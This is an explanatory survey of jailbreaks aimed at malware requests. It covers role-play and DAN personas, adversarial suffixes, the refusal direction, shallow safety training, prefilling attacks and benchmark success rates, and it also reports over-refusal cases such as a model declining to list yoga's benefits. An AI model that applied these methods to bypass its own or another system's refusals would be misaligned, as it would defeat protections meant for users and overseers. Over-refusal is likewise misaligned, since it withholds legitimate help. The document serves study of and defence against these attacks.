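# Role-play, reverse-psychology and adversarial-suffix jailbreaks, and what malware requests show about AI refusals

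## What refusals and jailbreaks are

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers most requests, but its developer trains it to decline some. A refusal occurs when the model declines a request it takes to be harmful, and requests for malicious software are a standard case. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, Kumari gives the example of an assistant that may refuse to explain how to develop malware or break into a computer system. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The word comes from consumer electronics, where it meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a device.

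The effect of a jailbreak depends heavily on the model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 264 hazardous requests, first unchanged and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworked requests, perhaps because they had learned to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. The benchmark has no separate category for malware, so these figures describe harmful requests in general.

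### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Underneath the chatbot is a large language model, a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From all the text so far the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

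$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on the earlier part of the answer as well as on the prompt. An answer that opens with an apology will probably become a refusal, while one that opens with agreement will probably comply. The software also usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

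In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large quantity of raw, low-quality internet data, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards agency NIST (2025). The resulting base model is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since many web pages contain lists of questions. It has also learned a good deal of the web's material on programming and computer security, including published analyses of old malware.

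Developers then train the base model further, in steps that NIST describes using OpenAI's InstructGPT as the example. They first train it on a comparatively small set of ideal assistant answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people compare different answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, the language model answers more prompts, and training adjusts its parameters to favour answers that the reward model scores highly. Using human comparisons this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Beyond the Safeguards* (Derner and Batistič, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT's security, says OpenAI used fine-tuning on a curated dataset and RLHF to make ChatGPT resist misuse.

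A model learns to refuse from both the examples and the rewards used in training. Some of the example answers politely decline a harmful request. When people compare answers, they favour a refusal over working instructions for something dangerous, and the reward model learns to score answers the same way. The result is a learned tendency to refuse, not a written rule such as "if the user asks for ransomware, decline" or a list of forbidden topics. Researchers have partly traced this tendency to a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

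A model learns to refuse from examples, so nobody sets the exact boundary of what it refuses. It may fail to refuse a harmful request phrased unlike anything in its safety training, and its tendency to refuse competes with its tendency to do what the user asks, which the same training produced. NIST sorts hand-written jailbreaks by which of these weaknesses they exploit. A model may also decline a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. The training leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, so a model that declines to write a piece of malware may still be able to write it.

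### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though writers often treat the two as the same. In a jailbreak, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the adversary is typically the user, who wants prohibited content and controls the prompt directly. In a prompt injection, the hostile instruction comes from outside content that the model handles for the user, such as a web page or a document. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a phishing email. The victim asks an AI agent to sort the unread mail, and the agent exposes the victim's contacts to the attacker. The attack is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST points out, and have no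 dependable way to tell them apart.

Sources differ on where to draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injections, defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain content that the model's safety training would withhold. It defines a prompt injection by its mechanism, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Under these definitions, an attack can be both or only one. Forcing a company's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks only the company's rules. If a model has no prior instructions, a role-play prompt sent to it is only a jailbreak, because there is nothing to override.

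In a January 2024 blog post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison argued that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly classed jailbreaking as prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", an attack by the system's primary user, that aims to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. It uses a separate term, "direct prompt injection", for a user's attempt to override higher-trust instructions, such as those of the application's designer. For malware requests, it is enough to distinguish the user from outside content, because the user typing the request is the one who wants the malware.

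### Malware and dual use

Malware is software that gets onto a computer without the user's consent and does harm, for instance by stealing passwords or money. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files and demands payment for the key. An information stealer searches a machine for saved passwords and similar data and sends them to the attacker. A keylogger records what the victim types. A worm copies itself from one machine to another. Anthropic published a longer list in 2026 for its Claude Fable 5 model. It includes trojans (malicious programs disguised as legitimate ones), backdoors, wipers and stalkerware, and it covers improving or debugging malware as well as writing it.

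Legitimate software does many of the same things as malware. Backup software encrypts files, remote-support tools capture the screen, and administrators scan their own networks. Security work overlaps with malware even more, because penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems before criminals do, need working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Knowledge or code that serves both defenders and attackers is called dual use, and Anthropic describes all security capabilities this way. It says that in activities like penetration testing and exploit development, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who does it and under what authorisation. A chatbot often has to rely on what the user says about both.

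Derner and Batistič ran into this difficulty with the ChatGPT of February 2023. They asked for proof-of-concept code for a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, and the model declined. They then said they were doing authorised testing. The model again declined to write malicious code, but it offered sample code for checking whether a system had the vulnerability. Derner and Batistič present this as a demonstration of malicious code generation. That description seems strong, since a real tester would have needed the same answer and would have obtained it with the same claim. The exchange does show that an unverified statement changed the outcome. Such a statement is a pretext if it is false about who is asking or why.

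Developers therefore have to draw the line as a matter of policy. Anthropic aims to block all malware development because it considers this work far more useful to attackers than to defenders, but it treats reverse engineering malware (taking a sample apart to see how it works) as benign. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, including techniques for evading detection.

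### The first jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon looked for ways around its refusals. The best-known prompts of 2022–2023 were called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". A DAN prompt told the model to take on a persona that ignored its developer's restrictions, and users put it before their actual request. Other prompts told the model to act as a version of itself in a supposed "Developer Mode", or as somebody's grandmother. People shared these prompts in online forums, and developers adjusted the models in response.

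*From ChatGPT to ThreatGPT*, a survey that appeared in July 2023, grouped jailbreaks, reverse psychology and prompt injection as attacks on ChatGPT and linked them to what an attacker might want from the model, from phishing emails to malware. To test malware requests, its team used a DAN prompt and asked about well-known ransomware, including WannaCry and REvil, as well as adware, spyware and a trojan. Even with this persona, the model declined several requests before the team got any code. According to the paper, the code "often resembled pseudocode", and some functions contained only comments on what they should do.

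The paper's grouping doesn't quite match current definitions. Reverse psychology is one way of jailbreaking a model, so it belongs in the first category. In one of the paper's two examples of prompt injection, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, typed a request into Microsoft's Bing chat to extract its hidden instructions, with no outside content involved. The paper's example of reverse psychology concerns websites for pirated films, so the malware results rest on the DAN persona. Those results come from individual conversations with GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They show that such answers were possible, but not how often a user could expect one.

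Role-play and reverse psychology, two of the prompt types that matter most for malware requests, were already in circulation by mid-2023, and anyone could write them by hand. A role-play prompt puts a request inside a character, a story or an assumed profession. A reverse-psychology prompt asks for forbidden content with the stated aim of avoiding or preventing it. Automated searches find adversarial suffixes, which are strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that make refusal less likely when added to a request.

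### Refusal as one layer among several

Most people use a language model as part of a product, and the model's own refusal is only one of the product's protections. The provider can also run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and can block them. It can monitor accounts and suspend those that look abusive, or limit some capabilities to vetted customers. Anthropic lists its layers for Fable 5 as classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. NIST describes detection systems as supplementary assurance, in keeping with the security principle of defence in depth, in which one barrier may hold if another fails. It also cautions that these systems are open to attack themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

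Outsiders often cannot tell which layer of safeguards was responsible when a chatbot reportedly "wrote malware" or "blocked" a request for it. A result from a commercial product may not hold for the same model without the product's other safeguards. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer faces only the trained refusal, unless they add safeguards of their own.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help with attack plans. Every platform refused at first, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, which names role-playing among the techniques the investigators then used. They also triggered other layers of safeguards, including removal of information and account suspensions, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds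 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports, but they obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. The scenarios were a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, not malware. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms.

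## How a refusal works inside the model

Safety training leaves much of a model's knowledge in place, so a jailbreak only has to stop the refusal. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why refusals fail. The first concerns the goals and coverage of safety training, the second a pattern in the model's internal activity, and the third the part of an answer that safety training affects most. The evidence for the first comes from the behaviour of commercial chatbots, while the rest comes from measurements inside open-weight models, most of them small.

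### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and some prompts put these goals in conflict, so that the model can decline only by disobeying an instruction or producing very improbable text. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training uses far more varied text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities that no safety example covered. It may then follow a request in an unusual form that it would have refused in plain English.

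The conflict between objectives already exists in the formula that developers optimise. In simplified form, the RLHF step for InstructGPT looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;+\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(\text{pre-training text})]$$

Here $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this step. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Only the reward term penalises harmful answers. The other terms keep the model close to $\pi_0$ and good at predicting ordinary text. Wei and colleagues argue that making the model larger does not remove this trade-off.

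To test their ideas, they took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and gave them to GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. They tried 30 prompting methods, one of which left the request unchanged, and labelled the answers by hand. When the requests were unchanged, GPT-4 complied with one of the 32 and Claude with none.

Some of the methods came in pairs that differed in only one ingredient. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when the prompt required it to begin with enthusiastic agreement, compared with 6% when it had to begin with a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal produced 25% compliance, and reversing those rules produced none. Competing objectives would predict these differences, but the numbers are small. Of 32 requests, GPT-4 complied with seven after the agreeable opening and two after the neutral one.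 The agreeable opening also failed on every request to Claude.

To test mismatched generalization, the team wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 complied with 34% of these requests and Claude with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, and 91% of its answers were unclear, because it mostly could not read the encoding. GPT-4's greater ability had created a weakness that the smaller model lacked. Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not solve the problem, since safety training has to cover every new capability. Training against one known type of jailbreak also did not protect a model from the rest. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt in the test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 requests.

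This evidence is all indirect, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers could not see inside the models or inspect their training data. The two failures are also hard to tell apart from outside. A strange instruction about how to begin an answer makes the model's objectives conflict, but safety training may also never have covered it. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons safeguards fail were not sufficiently understood.

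### The refusal direction

Researchers can study refusals more directly in open-weight models, because they can read and change the models' internal activity. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which each layer updates. The vector at the end of a prompt carries information about the whole request and the answer to come.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in these vectors. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the refusal direction:

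$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B}\mathbf{x}(t)$$

$H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activity for instruction $t$ at a particular layer and token position. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. The team kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

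A made-up model with only two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic. Suppose its average activity is $(4,1)$ on harmful requests and $(1,1)$ on harmless ones. The refusal direction is then

$$\mathbf{r} = (4,1) - (1,1) = (3,0)$$

A new request, such as one for a keylogger, produces the activity $(4,2)$. Its dot product with the refusal direction is $4 \times 3 + 2 \times 0 = 12$. A request at $(1,2)$ would score only 3. The second number has no effect on either score, because the two averages do not differ there. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call this dot product a prompt's refusal connectivity and find that adversarial suffixes tend to work by lowering it. Because the dot product grows with the length of $\mathbf{r}$, many papers report the cosine, which divides out the lengths of both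 vectors. Here the cosine is about 0.89, and a value of 1 would mean that the vectors point in exactly the same direction.

Researchers can also remove or add the direction. To remove it, they subtract the part of the activity that lies along it, which turns $(4,2)$ into $(0,2)$ and makes the dot product zero. To add it, they add $\mathbf{r}$ itself. The average harmless activity then becomes $(1,1) + (3,0) = (4,1)$, which is the harmful average.

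Arditi and colleagues tried both interventions on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Unaltered, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

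The paper concludes that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of its results casts doubt on "necessary". After the team permanently removed the direction from Llama-2 70B, attacks succeeded on 62.9% of 159 harmful requests, but on only 4.4% when the model received its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The three Qwen models tested this way reached 78% to 84% with their system prompts. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further analysis suggested that its wording did not explain the whole difference. Unless most of the unsuccessful answers failed for some other reason, Llama-2 could still refuse without the direction.

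### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from the desired effect instead of from averages. They used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that raise the probability of refusal steadily when added, stop refusals of harmful requests when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families they found many such directions, which together fill a cone:

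$$\mathbf{r} = \lambda_1 \mathbf{b}_1 + \dots + \lambda_N \mathbf{b}_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ are the edges of the cone, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights (not all zero) also controls refusal. The team then asked whether some of these directions work independently. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers can mix them. The team used a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected, and found several directions that passed. This suggests that subtracting averages finds one of many directions that control refusal.

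Part of the variety may come from the different reasons for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some sets called for refusal on safety grounds, while others left out information the model needed or asked for something it cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was only 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding any of the directions still had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, for instance from a statement of policy to a request for missing context. When the team removed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in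 the non-safety sets.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise separates refusals on safety grounds from refusals for lack of knowledge. Adding the direction for either kind made refusal more likely, strongly in Llama models and only slightly in Gemma models. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that a single global direction captures refusals of actually harmful requests whatever the task, while the directions behind over-refusal change from task to task. Removing the global direction would therefore be a poor fix for a model that refuses legitimate penetration testers, because it would weaken the refusals the developer wants to keep and correct the mistaken ones only incidentally.

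Other results are harder to reconcile with a single direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measured how well refusal could be read from the activity of Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the largest, a classifier that used the full activity scored 0.94, while the best single direction scored 0.85. The study also tested directions, layers and attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens), but found no compact part of the network that causes refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Removing the direction measured at the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals. Removing a direction taken from the last token of the reasoning reversed none, and removing one averaged over the reasoning stopped 88% of refusals,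 but only by making the output incoherent.

The findings on cones and multiple categories add detail to what Arditi and colleagues found. The GPT-OSS result contradicts it, at least for that model, because the intervention fails. Some of the disagreement may arise because not all papers subtract the same averages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compares refused prompts with non-refused ones instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. The two comparisons can give different vectors because models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones.

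### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". To address this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activity of three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) at two places in the prompt. The first was the last token of the request itself. The second was the last of the marker tokens that chat software adds after the request to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

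At the end of the request, vectors grouped mainly by harmfulness, so harmful instructions the model answered lay close to harmful ones it refused. At the last marker, vectors grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the harmful instructions it answered lay close to harmless ones it answered. Removing the markers also made all three models refuse less. Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of harmful instructions with the markers and 58.9% without them.

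Grouping alone doesn't show that the model uses the two signals differently, so the team designed a test in which the two should push the answer in opposite directions. They followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless instruction, the correct reply is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction altered the model's assessment of the request, whereas the refusal direction mainly made a refusing word more likely. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

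A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads only the harmfulness signal and tested it on successful jailbreaks. It flagged 91% to 100% of adversarial suffixes, depending on the model, but only 42% to 75% of persuasion prompts, some of which seem to change the model's assessment of harm itself. After fine-tuning on up to 400 examples of compliance, a model also accepted harmful instructions it had not seen before, yet its harmfulness signal for them was almost unchanged.

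The separation also helps explain over-refusal. When a model refused a harmless instruction, its activity at the end of the request usually represented the instruction as harmless, so the mistake seems to arise later, perhaps from a superficial feature such as an alarming word. The harmfulness direction also varied more across kinds of risk than the refusal direction did. If that holds for malware, a model may represent a ransomware request in a rather specific way and then refuse it through much the same mechanism as any other harmful request.

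### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied where safety training takes effect in a model's answer. A refusal usually begins with a stock phrase. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two such phrases 96.1% of the time. The team suspected that safety training had taught the model little more than to produce these phrases.

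The base models Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the researchers began the answer with a refusal phrase and let the model continue, those figures fell to between 1% and 16.4%, depending on the model and the phrase. In pre-training, a base model learns that writers who apologize and decline to provide something seldom go on to provide it. Safety training can therefore appear to work even if it changes only the first words of the answer.

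Next they compared each chat model with its base model along the text of harmful answers. At each position $k$ in answer $y$, they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which measures how much training has changed the model's predictions for the next token, given the part of the answer already written. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. An extreme case shows why this is a weakness. Since the probability of an answer is a product with one factor per token, training can bring a harmful answer's probability to zero through the first factor alone, even if every other factor is 1. The model then never starts the harmful answer, but would finish it with certainty if something else supplied the first token.

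The usual training methods do little to stop a model from continuing a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example answers for training don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has few harmful continuations to penalise. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so in 57%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the model's output most in the first tokens, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

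As a remedy, the team trained the chat model further on 256 synthetic examples in which a harmful answer begins and then abruptly turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model helpful. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the answer fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%. Adversarial suffixes are commonly optimised to make the model produce an agreeable opening itself, and their success rate on the same benchmark fell only by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still undo the training. A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), describes a staged training method that extends the effect deeper into the answer. It suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, on average across three models, and made the models more robust to supplied openings.

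### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Competing objectives and shallow training are two descriptions of the same weakness. Wei and colleagues suggested that once a model has begun an answer agreeably, its pre-training favours continuing over an abrupt reversal. Qi and colleagues measured how little safety training does to counter that tendency. The refusal direction is consistent with this account, since researchers usually extract it from activity at the tokens just before the answer, and that activity shapes the opening. However, Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token, so their main experiment cannot show whether it matters only at the start or throughout the answer.

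Because the model represents harm separately from refusal, measuring both signals could distinguish the two failures described in *Jailbroken*, which look alike from outside. If a jailbreak exploits competing objectives, the harmfulness signal should stay strong while the refusal signal drops. If it exploits mismatched generalization, the harmfulness signal should be weak too, because the model has not connected the unusual form with anything it learned to refuse. The suffix results match the pattern for competing objectives. Zhao and colleagues analysed suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates but not encoded requests, the clearest case of mismatched generalization, so their study does not test the second prediction.

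The model keeps track of harm after its first sentence, so "shallow" is also misleading if it suggests otherwise. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at various points within harmful answers and measured the model's internal activity there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly that activity distinguished harmful from harmless text. The model could recognize harm mid-answer, but ordinary training had not connected that recognition to a refusal.

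The explanations differ most over the remedy. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to the training formula and suggest that a full solution may require bringing human values into pre-training. The experiment with 256 examples makes at least one weakness look much easier to fix. But it repaired its target weakness far better than it protected against suffixes, and it did not show that a model would refuse requests in forms its safety training never covered. Deeper training looks worthwhile on this evidence, though it addresses only part of the problem Wei and colleagues described.

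### What small models leave unknown

Most measurements of what happens inside models come from small open ones. The largest model that Arditi and colleagues examined had 72 billion parameters, while Zhao, Qi, Joad and their colleagues all worked with models of 7 to 9 billion. Newer papers use models of similar size, such as the two 8-billion-parameter models in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, from November 2026. Outside researchers need a model's parameters to do this work, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release those of their flagship systems.

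Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not extend to larger or proprietary models. Size may not be the main factor, though. They found a working refusal direction in a model of 72 billion parameters, whereas the same kind of intervention failed in GPT-OSS-20B, which is much smaller but reasons before it answers. Differences in training could explain the failure, and so could the reasoning stage, which gives a model more chances to assess a request after the prompt has ended. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found that heavier safety training did not concentrate refusal in one place in a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, but it did not test the largest models.

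These studies therefore cannot establish whether one direction controls refusal in the most capable chatbots, whether those chatbots still recognise a request as harmful during a successful jailbreak, or how far into an answer their safety training affects what they write. Outsiders can still test how such a chatbot behaves, as Wei and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. But if it writes malware it should have refused to write, they cannot tell from the answer alone whether it failed to recognise the request as harmful or recognised it and complied anyway.

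## Role-play framings

A role-play framing changes the situation around a request for malware but leaves the request itself mostly unchanged. Kumari describes users who ask a model to act as a fictional character, a researcher or a cybersecurity expert free of the usual restrictions, hoping it will treat the request as part of the performance. A character, a fictional world and a profession each change a different part of the situation, so an explanation that fits one may not fit the others.

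### A character, a world or a profession

The simplest framing gives the model a character to play, such as DAN or the grandmother in early forum prompts. This changes the apparent speaker from the developer's assistant to a character with no rules. It does little to change the apparent purpose, since a user who asks DAN for ransomware still seems to want ransomware. The closest training examples are scripts, fan fiction and online role-playing games, where writers keep their characters consistent and villains rarely refuse requests.

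Other prompts describe a fictional world in which the forbidden act is normal. The speaker may be a character in that world or its narrator, and the request seems to serve the plot. Such prompts resemble novels and screenplays, whose writers use technical detail to make a story convincing. Cato Networks, a security company, used an invented world when it demonstrated how to get an information stealer from chatbots.

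A professional framing sets the request in the real world. The user claims to be a penetration tester with the client's permission or a teacher preparing a class, or asks the model to answer as a security consultant would. The model can keep its role as a helpful assistant, but the same code now appears to serve defence, and the prompt resembles security manuals, course material and published vulnerability reports. Criminals have used false claims of this kind as pretexts, but a user whose claim is true is asking for ordinary professional help, possibly in exactly the same words.

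Attackers also mix these framings with other techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which sorts jailbreak attempts by technique, found role-play to be the most common component of combined attacks. Role-play occurred 331 times, including 240 cases of a variant labelled "Virtual AI". Among attempts that used a single technique, "benign context framing" was the most common, with 51 cases.

### Jailbreak prompts in 2023

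Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The team compared the wording of the jailbreaks and found 131 groups of similar prompts, most of them very small. The earliest and most widespread of the large groups was DAN and its close variants. Other groups placed the model in a fictional world, demanded answers in narrative form, or declared the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules. Many prompts combined role-play with other techniques, so the success rates do not measure the effect of role-play alone.

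For the test, the team took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 30 questions in each of 13 forbidden categories, asking every question five times. That makes 107,250 samples. For questions about malware, six models gave the following shares of successful answers:

| Model | Question alone | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 64.0% | 100% |
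| GPT-4 | 7.3% | 56.8% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.0% | 54.3% | 96.0% |
| ChatGLM | 47.3% | 58.5% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 46.7% | 65.1% | 96.0% |
| Dolly | 86.7% | 87.8% | 96.0% |

The two OpenAI models refused most malware questions when the team asked them plainly, which left many refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. PaLM 2 answered about half of the questions without a jailbreak, and the average jailbreak prompt made almost no difference. An answer counted as successful if it addressed the question, for instance by giving steps for building a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) rather than just defining one. It did not have to contain working malware.

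Across all 13 categories, the prompts succeeded in 68.5% of cases on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. The November model refused even harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when the team put them inside prompts that no longer worked. But rewording the prompts restored part of their success, and one prompt from the smaller groups still worked 86.7% of the time unchanged.

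In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate personas automatically and tested them in 43 categories of prohibited content, collecting 1,935 answers from each model. With the personas, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.23% to 42.48% in GPT-4, from 1.40% to 61.03% in Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% in Vicuna-33B. The team had developed the method on GPT-4, so the Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B results show that it transfers to other models. GPT-4 also judged the answers and missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher.

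The increase over the baseline partly measures how readily the models took on objectionable characters, not only how often they answered questions they would otherwise have refused. Some of the questions printed in the paper are harmless in themselves. One asks how a person might spread their perspective widely, and another asks about the roles of men and women in society. A model without a persona can answer these harmlessly, but a bigoted persona turns the same question into a request for bigotry. The categories with the highest rates fit this reading, since xenophobia (96.30%), disinformation campaigns (82.96%) and sexism (80.74%) depend on voice and opinion, whereas an information stealer also needs working code.

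A later study, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), avoids this problem. It compares the same requests with and without role-play, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same format, and keeps only cases in which the model refused the request without role-play.

### Why a model can leave its assistant character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), the best-known account of role-play in language models, starts from next-token prediction. In this account, a dialogue system gives the model something like a script, which contains a description of the assistant's part followed by what the user types. The model continues with words that suit the part. Each new message extends the description and can overwrite it, so a user can lead the model into a part its designers never intended. The available parts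 come from the novels, screenplays, biographies and other texts in the training data.

The model also doesn't commit itself to one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a chatbot playing twenty questions. The chatbot has not picked an object at the start, and if the player asks it to generate the final answer again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. In the same way, many characters may be compatible with a conversation. A formula can express the idea:

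$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $P(c \mid x)$ is the weight that the prompt $x$ gives to it, and $P(y \mid x,c)$ is the probability that this character would give answer $y$. Suppose there are only two characters, an assistant who complies with a certain request 1% of the time and an outlaw who complies 90% of the time. If the plain request gives the assistant a weight of 95%, the probability of compliance is

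$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.90 \approx 0.05$$

If a role-play prompt reduces the assistant's weight to 40%, the probability becomes

$$0.40 \times 0.01 + 0.60 \times 0.90 \approx 0.54$$

The assistant character is as reluctant as before but has less influence on the answer. The formula describes behaviour, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents such characters. They reject the idea that a jailbreak exposes a model's true personality, because on their account a base model has none.

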